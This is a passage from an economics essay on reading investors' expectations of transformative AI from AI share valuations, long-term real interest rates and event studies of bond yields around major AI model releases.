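| 2% or 6% for ever | $60 | $33 | 80% |
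| 2% or 6% for ten years | $27.20 | $26.90 | 1% |
| 0% or 30% for ten years | $93 | $59 | 56% |

An analyst can ignore convexity for a mature company with a few years of mild uncertainty, but it matters much more for a company that could either stagnate or become enormous. In the last row, the analyst would infer growth of about 21 per cent a year, although investors' average forecast is only 15 per cent. These investors also think a very bad outcome is as likely as not. If growth turns out to be zero, a share that cost $93 is worth only $20, so a high price doesn't mean investors think success is likely.

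*Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2004) gives a more dramatic example. A share costs 50 times its next dividend, and investors require a 20 per cent return. If they know the dividend growth rate, it has to be 18 per cent to justify the price. If it could be anywhere in a range with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an average of 13.06 per cent is enough. But the top of that range is 19.99 per cent growth for ever, almost equal to the required return, and growth rates above 19 per cent account for about 62 per cent of the share's value despite having only a 7 per cent chance. The example illustrates the principle but is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Pastor and Veronesi base their estimates on a fuller model that limits how long high profits last.

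Convexity also raises the price more when the discount rate is low. At 10 per cent instead of 7, the company that might grow at 2 or 6 per cent for ever would be worth only 12.5 per cent more than the one whose growth is certain. So if investors accept a lower return on AI shares because the shares act as insurance, uncertainty about growth raises the price by more.

### What the two explanations predict about returns

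If investors hold AI shares as insurance, the shares should do worse than others in years without a disaster. In Chen's model with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, AI shares return about 5.8 per cent in a year without one, and other shares about 9.7 per cent. Recent returns show the opposite pattern. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured the growth of AI use from the records of OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. Each week they ranked US shares by how closely their prices had moved with that growth. Between March 2024 and March 2026, the top fifth returned about 0.6 percentage points a week more than the bottom fifth, which would compound to about 37 per cent a year. Excluding weeks when leading developers released new models, the gap was still 0.34 points a week.

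This result doesn't refute the insurance explanation, because a rising insurance premium produces high returns. If investors in Chen's model raised their estimate of the yearly chance from 0.1 to 1 per cent, AI shares would rise from 10.4 to 26.5 times dividends, a gain of about 155 per cent, and then return less. Borri and colleagues also acknowledge that the gap may reflect investors' changing views on which firms AI will help or hurt. Two years of an AI boom are too few to show what return investors expected.

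Evidence from longer periods is mixed. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Yanhui Shen, 2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of AI risk, and tested whether shares that respond to each type of news earn different returns. News about social and environmental harm, including job losses, had no reliable effect on returns. This counts against the insurance explanation, but only weakly, because the category also covers data centres' energy use and environmental damage, which affect firms in different ways. *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Kris Shen, 2025) found that AI opportunities go with lower expected returns, as the insurance explanation predicts, while uncertainty about regulation raises them.

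Babina, Fedyk and colleagues found that companies which invest more in AI develop a higher market beta, meaning that their shares rise and fall more with the whole market. Such shares are normally poor insurance because they lose most when other investments do badly. But market beta is a poor test of protection against displacement, because a share can rise with the market and still pay out when wages collapse. In Chen's singularity, ordinary shares also rise, and the household becomes poorer because it loses other income, mainly wages.

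Uncertainty about growth leads to different predictions. It mostly concerns individual companies, so investors can spread the risk across many shares and don't require a different return for it. (In Pastor and Veronesi's later work on technological revolutions, the risk becomes harder to spread as the whole economy adopts the technology.) But share prices should fall relative to book value as investors learn how profitable a company is. In US data from 1963 to 2000, the median newly listed company sold for 2.25 times book value, and the median ten-year-old company for 1.25 times. Among companies that paid no dividends, the ratio differed by almost 27 per cent between otherwise identical one-year-old and five-year-old companies.

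Excessive optimism about young companies would produce a similar decline, and average returns were negative in the first three years after listing. Pastor and Veronesi still found the link with age after they allowed for later profits and returns, so disappointment doesn't seem to explain the whole link. The evidence is stronger for uncertainty than for insurance, but it comes from thousands of ordinary companies. Anthropic fits the pattern because it is young and its share price is very volatile. Microsoft and Alphabet have decades of accounts, so uncertainty should raise their prices much less.

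### Do buyers want insurance?

Most people who buy AI shares say they expect to make money from them. *The Motley Fool's 2026 AI Survey* (Cable, 2026) found that around 60 per cent of respondents were confident of strong long-term returns. Janus Henderson's *2026 investor survey perspectives on AI* (2026) found that 61 per cent of 1,000 affluent Americans expected AI to help returns over five years. People who knowingly bought AI shares as insurance would expect lower returns from them than from other shares, so these answers are some evidence against the idea that investors buy them for that reason.

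Some people buy AI shares as protection. The personal-finance blog Financial Samurai's *The Main Way To Save Your Children From AI Is To Invest* describes a plan to build up $250,000 in AI investments for a child who may struggle to find work, while assuming returns of only 2 to 8 per cent a year. Such fears are common. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average US worker sees a 20 per cent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. But these fears affect share prices only if the people who have them also have money to invest. People who depend most on their wages usually own few shares, and the rich investors who own most shares may expect to gain from AI. Insurance therefore probably explains less of AI share prices than it does in Chen's model, which assumes a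 single typical household.

The surveys are easier to reconcile with uncertainty about growth. Someone who buys "for growth" may think very fast growth is possible but not likely. In the Janus Henderson survey, 67 per cent also worried about an AI bubble in the next 12 months, so at least 28 per cent both feared a bubble and expected AI to help returns.

### How much growth would Anthropic still need?

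In the earlier calculation, investors required a 10 per cent return, and Anthropic's revenue had to grow by 47 per cent a year for five years. If they accept 7 per cent because they value the shares as insurance, the revenue needed in year five falls from about $470 billion to $409 billion, and the required growth falls to 43 per cent a year.

Now suppose investors are also unsure about growth, and see equal chances of 20 per cent a year and some much faster rate. For revenue in year five to average $409 billion, the faster rate has to be about 57 per cent, which makes the average of the two rates 39 per cent. So even with generous allowances for insurance and uncertainty, investors still expect Anthropic's revenue to grow about sixfold in five years, averaged across the two outcomes, or about fivefold if it grows at the average rate each year.

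## What long-term interest rates say about transformative AI

Long-term interest rates are better evidence of whether investors expect transformative AI than Anthropic's share price is, because rates depend on how rich savers in general expect to be and whether they expect to be alive. Anthropic's revenue could grow sixfold without changing how most people live, so even a correct reading of its share price wouldn't answer this question.

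In a 2023 blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors who expected transformative AI within a few decades would push long-term real interest rates far above their usual level. Rates at the time were low. The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6 per cent, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at minus 2.4 per cent. The three writers concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the bond market was badly wrong.

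The post said that uncertainty about the future didn't change its core logic. The academic paper it grew into later that year, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), allowed that news which raised expected growth could still lower interest rates if it also made growth uncertain enough. The December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, still predicted that the prospect of either rapid growth or extinction would raise long-term rates substantially. Andrews and Farboodi cite the 2026 version for both that prediction and the warning that uncertainty pushes rates down.

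### Why abundance and extinction both raise interest rates

Consider someone who can spend a dollar now or lend it for a year at a real rate r. Lending makes sense if the extra spending next year is worth more to them than a dollar of spending today. Savers stop adding to their loans when the two are equal:

1 = e^(r − ρ − δ) × E[(C₁ ÷ C₀)^(−γ)]

Here ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next. Risk aversion, γ, determines how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If consumption growth follows a bell curve with mean g and variance v, the average on the right equals e^(−γg + ½γ²v). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the interest-rate rule:

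r = ρ + γg − ½γ²v + δ

Expected growth and expected extinction both raise the real interest rate because they give people less reason to save. Suppose impatience is 1 per cent and γ is 1 (log utility). The real rate is then 3 per cent if everyone is certain of 2 per cent growth, and 31 per cent if everyone is certain of 30 per cent growth, which is how Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well. No real rate in the data for their original post exceeded 5 per cent.

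A 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction raises the real interest rate by one percentage point. The risk of a disaster that would leave people alive but poor lowers the rate, because a safe payment would be very valuable after such a disaster and people save more to prepare for it.

With log utility and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in growth, the uncertainty term lowers the one-year rate by only 0.02 points. But if investors are equally unsure about average growth over the next 30 years, the range of outcomes is much wider because the differences compound. The uncertainty term then lowers the 30-year yield by 0.6 points, or by 2.4 points if γ is 2.

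### Do higher growth forecasts go with higher rates?

To test the growth term, Chow and colleagues used ten-year forecasts that the survey firm Consensus Economics had collected from professional forecasters in 89 countries over about 30 years. They compared the growth forecasts with ten-year real interest rates. For 14 countries, they measured real rates using yields on inflation-linked bonds. For the larger group, they took ordinary bond yields and subtracted forecast inflation and an allowance for the risk of government default.

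The table shows how many percentage points the real rate rises, on average, for each extra point of expected growth. Each cell gives two estimates, one for GDP growth and one for consumption growth, with the number of observations in brackets.

| What they compared | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds less forecast inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 and 0.65 (about 400) | 0.19 and 0.19 (1,704 to 2,036) |
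| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.50 and 0.99 (370 to 389) | 0.23 and 0.42 (1,636 to 1,945) |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 and 0.44 (284 to 293) | 0.28 and 0.33 (1,326 to 1,546) |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 and 0.63 (183) | 0.82 and 0.89 (890 to 1,009) |

All the estimates are positive, and they average about 0.5, half of what log utility implies. At 0.5, a rise in growth from 2 to 30 per cent would still add 14 percentage points to the real interest rate, an obvious change, but a rise from 2 to 5 per cent would add only 1.5 points.

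The estimates are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Changes in expected growth account for at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates, so other forces matter far more in ordinary times. The sample also leaves out cases where the ten-year forecast for GDP growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, although most results remain significant with those cases included. Transformative AI would move the forecast by 28 points, so using these estimates to predict its effect means extrapolating far beyond the data.

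Earlier studies often found a weak or even negative link between growth and real rates. According to Andrews and Farboodi, those studies used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both. Short-term rates can hide the long-run link because a central bank that raises them slows the economy for a year or two.

No bond market has ever priced an approaching extinction, so the evidence for that term comes from individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which lowers life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Expecting extinction could reduce saving even more, because people who expect to die young may still save for their children, and extinction would remove that reason too.

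### How much a 30-year yield can reveal

The 31 per cent real rate applies only if everyone is certain of the boom. Suppose instead that investors see a probability p that growth will jump to 30 per cent a year after year ten, and expect 2 per cent growth otherwise. They have log utility and see no risk of extinction, so the real rate without a boom is 3 per cent.

By year 30, the boom would make people about 270 times richer than they would otherwise be (e^(0.28 × 20)), and an extra dollar would be worth about 1/270 as much to them. A bond that pays a dollar in year 30 is therefore almost worthless if the boom happens, so its price today falls by almost exactly the fraction p. Spread over 30 years, that fall raises the yearly yield by about

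−ln(1 − p) ÷ 30

| Chance of the boom | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.6 |
| 100% | 18.7 |

A one in ten chance of the fastest growth in history would raise the 30-year real yield by about a third of a percentage point. The same chance of extinction before year 30 would raise it by about as much. Higher risk aversion wouldn't make the effect of a possible boom much larger, because the bond is already worth almost nothing to investors in the boom. By comparison, the US 30-year real rate rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6 per cent at the end of that year.

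Comparing bonds of different maturities helps a little. In this example the ten-year yield stays at 3 per cent, so the whole effect falls on the interest rate between years 10 and 30. That rate rises by 0.5 percentage points if p is 10 per cent and by 3.4 percentage points if p is 50 per cent.

On 31 March 2026, Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75 per cent, its highest in 20 to 25 years, in an interview for Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). To turn that into a probability, an analyst has to guess what the yield would be if nobody expected transformative AI:

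| Guess for the 30-year real yield without transformative AI | Implied chance of the boom |
|---|---|
| 2.75% | 0% |
| 2.25% | 14% |
| 1.75% | 26% |
| 1.25% | 36% |

Any of these guesses is reasonable, so the 30-year yield is consistent both with investors never having thought about transformative AI and with their giving it a one in three chance. The yield does rule out near-certainty, because a 90 per cent chance of the boom would fit a yield of 2.75 per cent only if the yield without AI were about minus 5 per cent.

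Ten-year yields are a better test of whether investors expect a boom very soon. A 50 per cent chance that growth jumps to 30 per cent after year five would add 4.7 percentage points to the ten-year real yield. That yield was roughly 2.5 per cent in early December 2026, so if investors expected such a chance, the yield without AI would have to be about minus 2 per cent. If the rule is right, bond investors as a group do not think explosive growth within five years is likely.

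Milder acceleration is much harder to detect. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin said 5 per cent annual growth would be astounding but hard to read from interest rates. In the example, a 30 per cent chance of 5 per cent growth after year ten raises the 30-year yield by only half a percentage point. AI investors could do very well in an economy growing at that rate.

### Reasons the rule might fail

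Some people may respond to the prospect of transformative AI by saving more, because their wealth could determine how much of the AI they own. Maresca (2025) models this competition in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. When transformative AI arrives in the model, it takes over all human work, and each household receives AI workers in proportion to the capital it owns then. Households prepare by saving about 80 per cent of output, which Maresca admits is extreme.

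Interest rates rise in the model even though people save so much. Households get more AI workers by owning capital but not by lending money, so lenders demand extra interest to make up for the workers they forgo. The table shows first-year interest rates under two sets of beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive, one from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the other from the forecasting website Metaculus.

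| Beliefs | One-year rate, no race | One-year rate, race | 30-year rate, no race | 30-year rate, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.1% | 9.9% | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus | 3.1% | 16.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |

Even without the race, these forecasts imply 30-year rates at least twice the actual 2.75 per cent of March 2026, so a race to own capital would make them even harder to reconcile with actual rates. But this result assumes that bonds don't count in the race. If bondholders could sell their bonds and buy capital just before transformative AI arrived, they would lose little by lending. Their extra saving would then push interest rates down.

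Maresca later found a different way for rates to fall. In the model described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this can happen because good news about AI may shift wealth to people who own risky assets and leave the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expecting to be poorer. The g in the rule is the growth those savers expect in their own consumption, which can be negative while the economy booms.

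In the original post, Chow and colleagues gave two answers to worries about inequality. They argued that asset prices depend most on the views of the wealthy, so interest rates would still rise if only a small elite expected to become very rich and wanted to spend early. They also argued that growth above 30 per cent would be impossible without benefits for the whole economy. The first answer assumes that people who expect to become rich can borrow against their prospects, which is easier for someone who already owns AI shares than for someone who will found a company in ten years. The second is more persuasive for growth of 30 per cent than for the 11 per cent in Maresca's model.

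Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, objects that economic growth can mean either more of the same goods or new goods that people couldn't buy before at any price. If doctors in 2045 can sell ten extra years of healthy life, a dollar may be worth more then than today, even to someone much richer, and people will save for it. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates, though the prospect of extinction would still raise rates. Past growth also brought new goods, from antibiotics to smartphones, and real rates still tended to rise with expected growth. The objection is therefore strong only if AI brings more new goods, relative to cheaper old ones, than earlier technologies did.

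A higher risk of extinction should tilt people towards spending now, because a dollar saved is wasted in every future where humanity doesn't survive. Some readers of the post objected that savings matter only if humanity survives, so a sensible person plans for survival. That doesn't remove the reason to spend more now, but their doubt that people would really go on a spending spree is harder to answer. With log utility, the fraction of lifetime wealth that people spend each year equals their rate of impatience plus the yearly chance of extinction, so a 1 per cent chance would make someone with 1 per cent impatience double their spending. Few households are likely to react that strongly to a risk they can't see, and if their reaction is weaker, low interest rates are weak evidence that the risk is small.

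### Long timelines or an inefficient market?

Chow and colleagues wrote that readers could either trust the market and conclude that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or conclude that the market was wrong and try to profit from it. The case for trusting the market is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already include what investors know, because anyone who knew better could make money by trading until the price was right. If the market was wrong, by Chow and colleagues' rough estimate, investors could make at least $1 trillion in US government bonds alone.

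Halperin would prefer a more direct measure. In *Basil Halperin*, an episode of Benzell and Fradkin's podcast, he complained that nobody runs a long-horizon prediction market on when advanced AI will arrive. The best he knew of was a market on whether an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030. Metaculus collects forecasts but doesn't give forecasters a financial reason to keep them accurate.

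Someone who thinks the bond market is wrong to expect low rates can borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back later for less if rates rise. Suppose a trader sees a 50 per cent chance of the boom and other investors see none. If the others came to share the trader's estimate, the price of a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end would halve, and the trader would keep the difference. But if the yield first fell by one percentage point, the price would rise by 35 per cent, and the trader would have to post more collateral or close the bet at a loss. The trader also owes the bond's return for as long as the bet lasts.

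Investors who correctly forecast transformative AI may still not benefit from betting on it. If AI causes a boom, they will hardly need the winnings when they arrive, and if it causes extinction, nobody can collect. The bet is worth making only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to enjoy the money. A 30-year bond could therefore stay mispriced for years even if well-informed people notice, so the lack of a correction is only modest evidence that the price is right.

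Borrowing works better for people who expect transformative AI because it doesn't depend on anyone else changing their mind. A philanthropist who expects it in ten years could borrow at a fixed long-term rate today and spend the money on AI safety now. But few people can borrow at the government's rate, and those who are wrong about AI still have to repay the loan.

The bet on higher rates made money. Between the end of 2022 and March 2026, the 30-year real rate rose from 1.6 to 2.75 per cent, enough to cut the inflation-adjusted price of a single-payment 30-year bond by more than a fifth. The rise is weak evidence about AI, because Halperin himself thinks central banks' fight against inflation is the likely reason rates have risen since the pandemic.

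Critics also suspected that few bond traders in 2023 had any probability of transformative AI in mind, in which case yields reflected no judgement about it to trust. That has become harder to believe, since bond yields now move around the time major AI models are released. Someone can also take the chance of explosive growth seriously and still think the market is roughly right, because in the example above a one in four chance raises the 30-year yield by only about one percentage point.

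### Why has the natural rate risen since 2020?

Interpreting long-term yields requires an estimate of what rates would be without AI, and that baseline may have changed. Economists track it through the natural rate, or r*, the short-term real interest rate that would hold once temporary shocks had passed. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that many US estimates of r* have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, after falling for decades. Surveys of forecasters, the projections of Federal Reserve officials and models based on bond prices all show this rise. In the survey of professional forecasters, r* fell by a little over two percentage points before the pandemic and has since risen by one.

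If expectations of transformative AI had raised the 30-year yield by one percentage point, the formula above would put the chance of a boom or extinction at about 26 per cent. If government borrowing caused the rise instead, the yield would have risen just as much without AI, and today's high rates are no sign that investors expect transformative AI.

Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI will raise or lower r*. Governor Michael Barr argued in 2026 that AI will raise it, because companies will borrow to invest in the technology and households that expect higher wages will save less. He had already raised his estimate modestly because of higher productivity. Stephen Miran, while a governor, and Kevin Warsh, now the Fed's chair, have argued that AI raises output and lowers costs enough for the Fed to keep interest rates lower without causing inflation. Governor Christopher Waller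 has focused more on government deficits, which he expects to raise r*.

Barr's argument applies the interest-rate rule and adds extra demand for loans. Halperin cited Meta's bond issue of about $27 billion as an example of borrowing that is probably already raising rates. Miran and Warsh could be right for a few years if AI raises output before it raises spending. But rates seem less likely to stay low after households and companies begin to spend their higher incomes, unless most of the gains go to people who save them.

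PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* makes a better case for lower rates. PIMCO, a large bond investor, argues that workers who fear for their jobs will save more as a precaution, and that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer. It also argues that AI may enrich a smaller group than the technology boom of the 1990s, which spread its gains widely. Tyler Cowen, the economist who co-writes Marginal Revolution, instead predicted in a newspaper column that AI would push real rates up for a considerable time.

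Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, notes that output per hour ended the 1990s boom 14 per cent above its earlier trend, and that real rates in August 2026 were lower than a lasting boom of that kind would suggest. So even after the recent rise in rates, bond investors don't seem to expect a repeat of the 1990s.

The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause of much of the rise in r*. In the models based on bond prices, most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. Christensen and Rudebusch found that news about AI, deficits and monetary policy explains little of the increase, and call its cause a puzzle.

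## How bonds and shares move when new AI models are released

An analyst who looks only at the level of interest rates has to guess what they would be without AI. Studying changes over a few days or weeks avoids most of that guesswork, because slow forces such as an ageing population have little effect on rates in that time. If yields shift repeatedly when laboratories release important new models, investors are probably revising their expectations about AI. Economists call this test an event study.

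### How an event study works

A single release proves very little. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, so nobody can tell how much of that month's movement in bond prices came from AI. Averaging over many releases helps, because unrelated news should push yields up about as often as down. Andrews and Farboodi applied the method to US government bonds. The July 2026 version of their study had five steps:

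1. Choose the dates. They took major releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the laboratories that ranked highest most consistently on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. This gave 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025, 16 of them in 2025.
2. Choose a window around each date. They tried 15 trading days before and after each release, and also 30. The window starts early because some people see a model before the public does.
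3. Estimate how much yields typically change on each day of the window, and add up the changes.
4. Work out how often chance alone would produce a total that large.
5. Separate the releases that were good news about AI progress from those that were bad news, and repeat.

The third step is harder than it sounds, because the windows overlap. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 three days later, so 25 February was one day after the first release and two days before the second. A simple average would count that day's change in full for both. Andrews and Farboodi instead used a regression, which splits the change between them. Leaving aside other releases nearby, it treats the day as

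change in yield on 25 February = a₊₁ + a₋₂ + noise

where a₊₁ is the typical change one day after a release and a₋₂ the typical change two days before one. The regression estimates these effects together from three years of daily data. It works fully only if all releases have similar effects and the effects simply add up. Even then, few ordinary days remain for comparison. With 30 days on each side, the average trading day in the sample falls inside more than two windows.

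For the fourth step, Andrews and Farboodi used two main tests. One is a permutation test, which picks random trading days as fake release dates, with as many in each year as there were real ones, and repeats the whole calculation. Doing this 5,000 times shows how unusual the real result is. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases had no effect on yields.

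The permutation test assumes that release dates are random within each year, which may be wrong because one laboratory's release can lead another to release sooner. The time-shift test instead keeps the real release dates, including any clusters, and shifts the bond data up to 199 trading days earlier or later. This requires a long stretch of data after each release, so the researchers had to leave out the last eight releases.

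The fifth step uses a Metaculus question about when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic skills and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13.

### Yields fell, mostly after good news about AI

On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 days before the release. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases when Metaculus forecasts moved to earlier dates, and the other 13 releases had no clear effect.

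Andrews and Farboodi tested seven maturities of ordinary bonds and five of inflation-protected bonds. With 12 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46 per cent. Yields move together, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5 per cent. The researchers corrected for this by comparing the largest move among the 12 bonds with the largest moves that chance would produce. The table shows the corrected p-values:

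| Releases | Days on each side | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later forecasts | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 with later forecasts | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, the result is significant at the 5 per cent level only in the permutation test with the shorter window. The result for the 17 good-news releases is stronger and is significant in three of four tests.

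Finding a clear effect in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, so Andrews and Farboodi also ranked all 30 releases by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and compared this with the ranking by change in yield. In the shorter window, yields tended to fall more when the forecast moved further toward an earlier date. For ten-year inflation-protected bonds, the rank correlation was 0.61 (1 would mean identical rankings), with a corrected p-value of 0.003. In the longer window the p-value was 0.441, so the result depends heavily on the choice of window.

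Yields didn't rise around the 13 releases treated as bad news about AI, though they should have if good news lowers them. One possible reason is that these releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will arrive before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around these 13 releases and 1.3 around the other 17. This evidence is weak, because nearly all of the change came in 2022 and 2023. By autumn 2023 the forecast was above 95 per cent and had little room to rise.

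Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares reacted consistently to either group of releases. Shareholders may still have responded to the news. If Nvidia's price typically moves by 3 per cent a day, chance alone would typically move it by about 17 per cent over 31 days (3 × √31), and the average over 30 separate windows of that length would still vary by about 3 per cent. A real gain of 2 or 3 per cent per release could not be distinguished from chance. Higher expected profits could also have offset the effect of a higher equity risk premium on share prices.

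### Leaks, other news and too few releases

News about a model often leaks before its release. The AI evaluator METR had access to GPT-4.5 a week early, and US and British government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before the public could use it. If investors learn about a model before the window opens, the study underestimates the effect of the news.

A longer window catches more leaks but also lets in more unrelated news. Christensen and Rudebusch therefore prefer three-day windows, reasoning that investors with money at stake have good reason to react quickly. But some reactions are slow. Nvidia's shares fell sharply a week after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and a three-day window around the release would miss the fall.

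Even the release dates can be wrong. Andrews and Farboodi dated Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 30 January 2025, but Christensen and Rudebusch moved it seven weeks earlier, to 11 December 2024, after checking Google's record of changes. One wrong date probably matters little, because Andrews and Farboodi's results changed little when they left out any single release. When they left out two or three, yields still fell around the good-news releases, but for some combinations the result was no longer statistically significant.

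Laboratories might also happen to release models when other news is moving the bond market. To check for this, Andrews and Farboodi drew their fake release dates from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports, Treasury auctions and other regular events. At long maturities, the falls around the 17 good-news releases were still unusually large.

Christensen and Rudebusch found that estimates of r*, the long-run real interest rate, fell by a total of 0.28 percentage points on average in the three-day windows around AI releases. The estimates also fell by 0.23 points around Fed meetings, whose windows covered more days, but rose by more than a point over the whole period. Falls around scheduled or widely reported news are therefore not unique to AI, which gives some reason for caution about attributing the falls around releases to AI.

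### The effects seem too large when added up

If each release permanently lowered long-term yields by 0.1 percentage points, 30 releases would lower them by three points. But the US 30-year real rate rose by more than one point between the end of 2022 and March 2026, so other forces would have had to raise it by more than four points. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, raised this problem with the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study. The estimates in that version implied that the releases of 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term Treasury yields by 1.5 points, when those yields averaged only about 4.25 per cent.

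The sum of the effects could be wrong if they fade. Andrews and Farboodi followed yields for six weeks after each release, which isn't long enough to show that a change is permanent. Investors might also revise their views in the opposite direction between releases.

Björkegren suggested another answer, which is that the study had left out most open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, whereas users can reach a closed model only through the company that owns it. Björkegren compared 23 open and 24 closed releases, using windows of 15 trading days on each side:

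| Change in 30-year yield | After closed releases | After open releases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasury bonds | −0.13 to −0.18 points | +0.11 to +0.15 points |
| Inflation-protected bonds | −0.07 to −0.10 | +0.07 to +0.09 |

The average effect across both kinds of release was close to zero, and the implausible total disappeared. The effect on inflation-protected bonds was smaller, which suggests that part of the movement came from changes in expected inflation.

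The evidence that yields fell after closed releases is stronger than the evidence that they rose after open ones. For ordinary 30-year bonds, the p-values were 0.01 or less for closed releases and 0.04 to 0.08 for open ones. In some checks, Björkegren couldn't clearly distinguish the rise after open releases from the general upward trend in yields.

Björkegren also split the releases by the models' performance, their distance from the technology frontier and the direction of Metaculus forecasts, but found no meaningful difference for any split. The Metaculus result conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main finding. Different samples may explain some of the conflict, since about half of Björkegren's releases were open models. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, which mostly release open models, yields still fell around good news, but the evidence was weaker.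 With only a few dozen releases, researchers who try enough splits will eventually find a striking contrast by chance.

Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four estimates of r* over the three-day windows around 26 AI releases up to September 2025. Each estimate fell by a total of between 0.23 and 0.35 percentage points. Counting all days, the same estimates rose by between 0.96 and 1.47 points from their lows in 2020 or 2021, so news from AI releases can't explain the rise.

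In the same windows, the ordinary ten-year yield fell by about one percentage point in total (an average of 0.0132 points a day over 75 days). PIMCO, using its own count of release days, also found a total fall of about one point. That is roughly 0.04 points per release, less than half the effect in the longer windows. A one-point fall is easier to believe than a three-point fall, though still large for a few dozen product launches.

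AI can also push interest rates up on days when nobody releases a model. According to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), technology companies had borrowed $250 billion in bond markets by early June 2026. Analysts partly blamed AI investment for the sell-off in May that took 30-year yields to their highest level since 2007. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) suggests that this effect is limited, because investors increasingly treat AI companies' bonds as riskier than Treasury bonds and so as a poorer substitute. Still, an event study of release dates would miss most of this borrowing, so it could find that new models lower interest rates a little even if AI raises them overall.

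### Why might good news about AI lower interest rates?

Bond yields fell around the releases that seemed to bring transformative AI closer. By the interest-rate rule in the previous section, they should have risen if the releases led investors to expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

The rule is consistent with this if the releases made investors expect less growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, meaning either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi calculated how large those changes would have to be, using real interest rates for the period from ten to twenty years ahead, when AI should have had time to affect the economy. The average release lowered these rates by 0.098 percentage points. To explain that drop, expected growth would have to fall by 0.049 points a year if risk aversion is 2, or the yearly chance of an extreme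 outcome would have to fall by 0.098 points. Greater uncertainty about growth would have lowered the more distant rates most, but the data show no such pattern.

Over 30 releases, these changes add up to a fall of 1.47 points in expected growth or 2.93 points in yearly risk, and neither total is believable. If investors had expected 2 per cent growth at the start, they would now expect only about 0.5 per cent. For the yearly risk to fall by 2.93 points, investors must have put it at 2.93 per cent or more in late 2022. A risk of that size would by itself add almost three points to long-term real rates, but the 30-year real rate was only 1.6 per cent at the end of that year.

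A lower risk of extinction can't fully explain the changes in bond prices. Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds would both be worthless after an extinction, so a change in that risk moves their prices by the same proportion. But at maturities of nine years and more, the price of ordinary bonds rose relative to that of inflation-protected ones. Investors may also have come to expect lower inflation.

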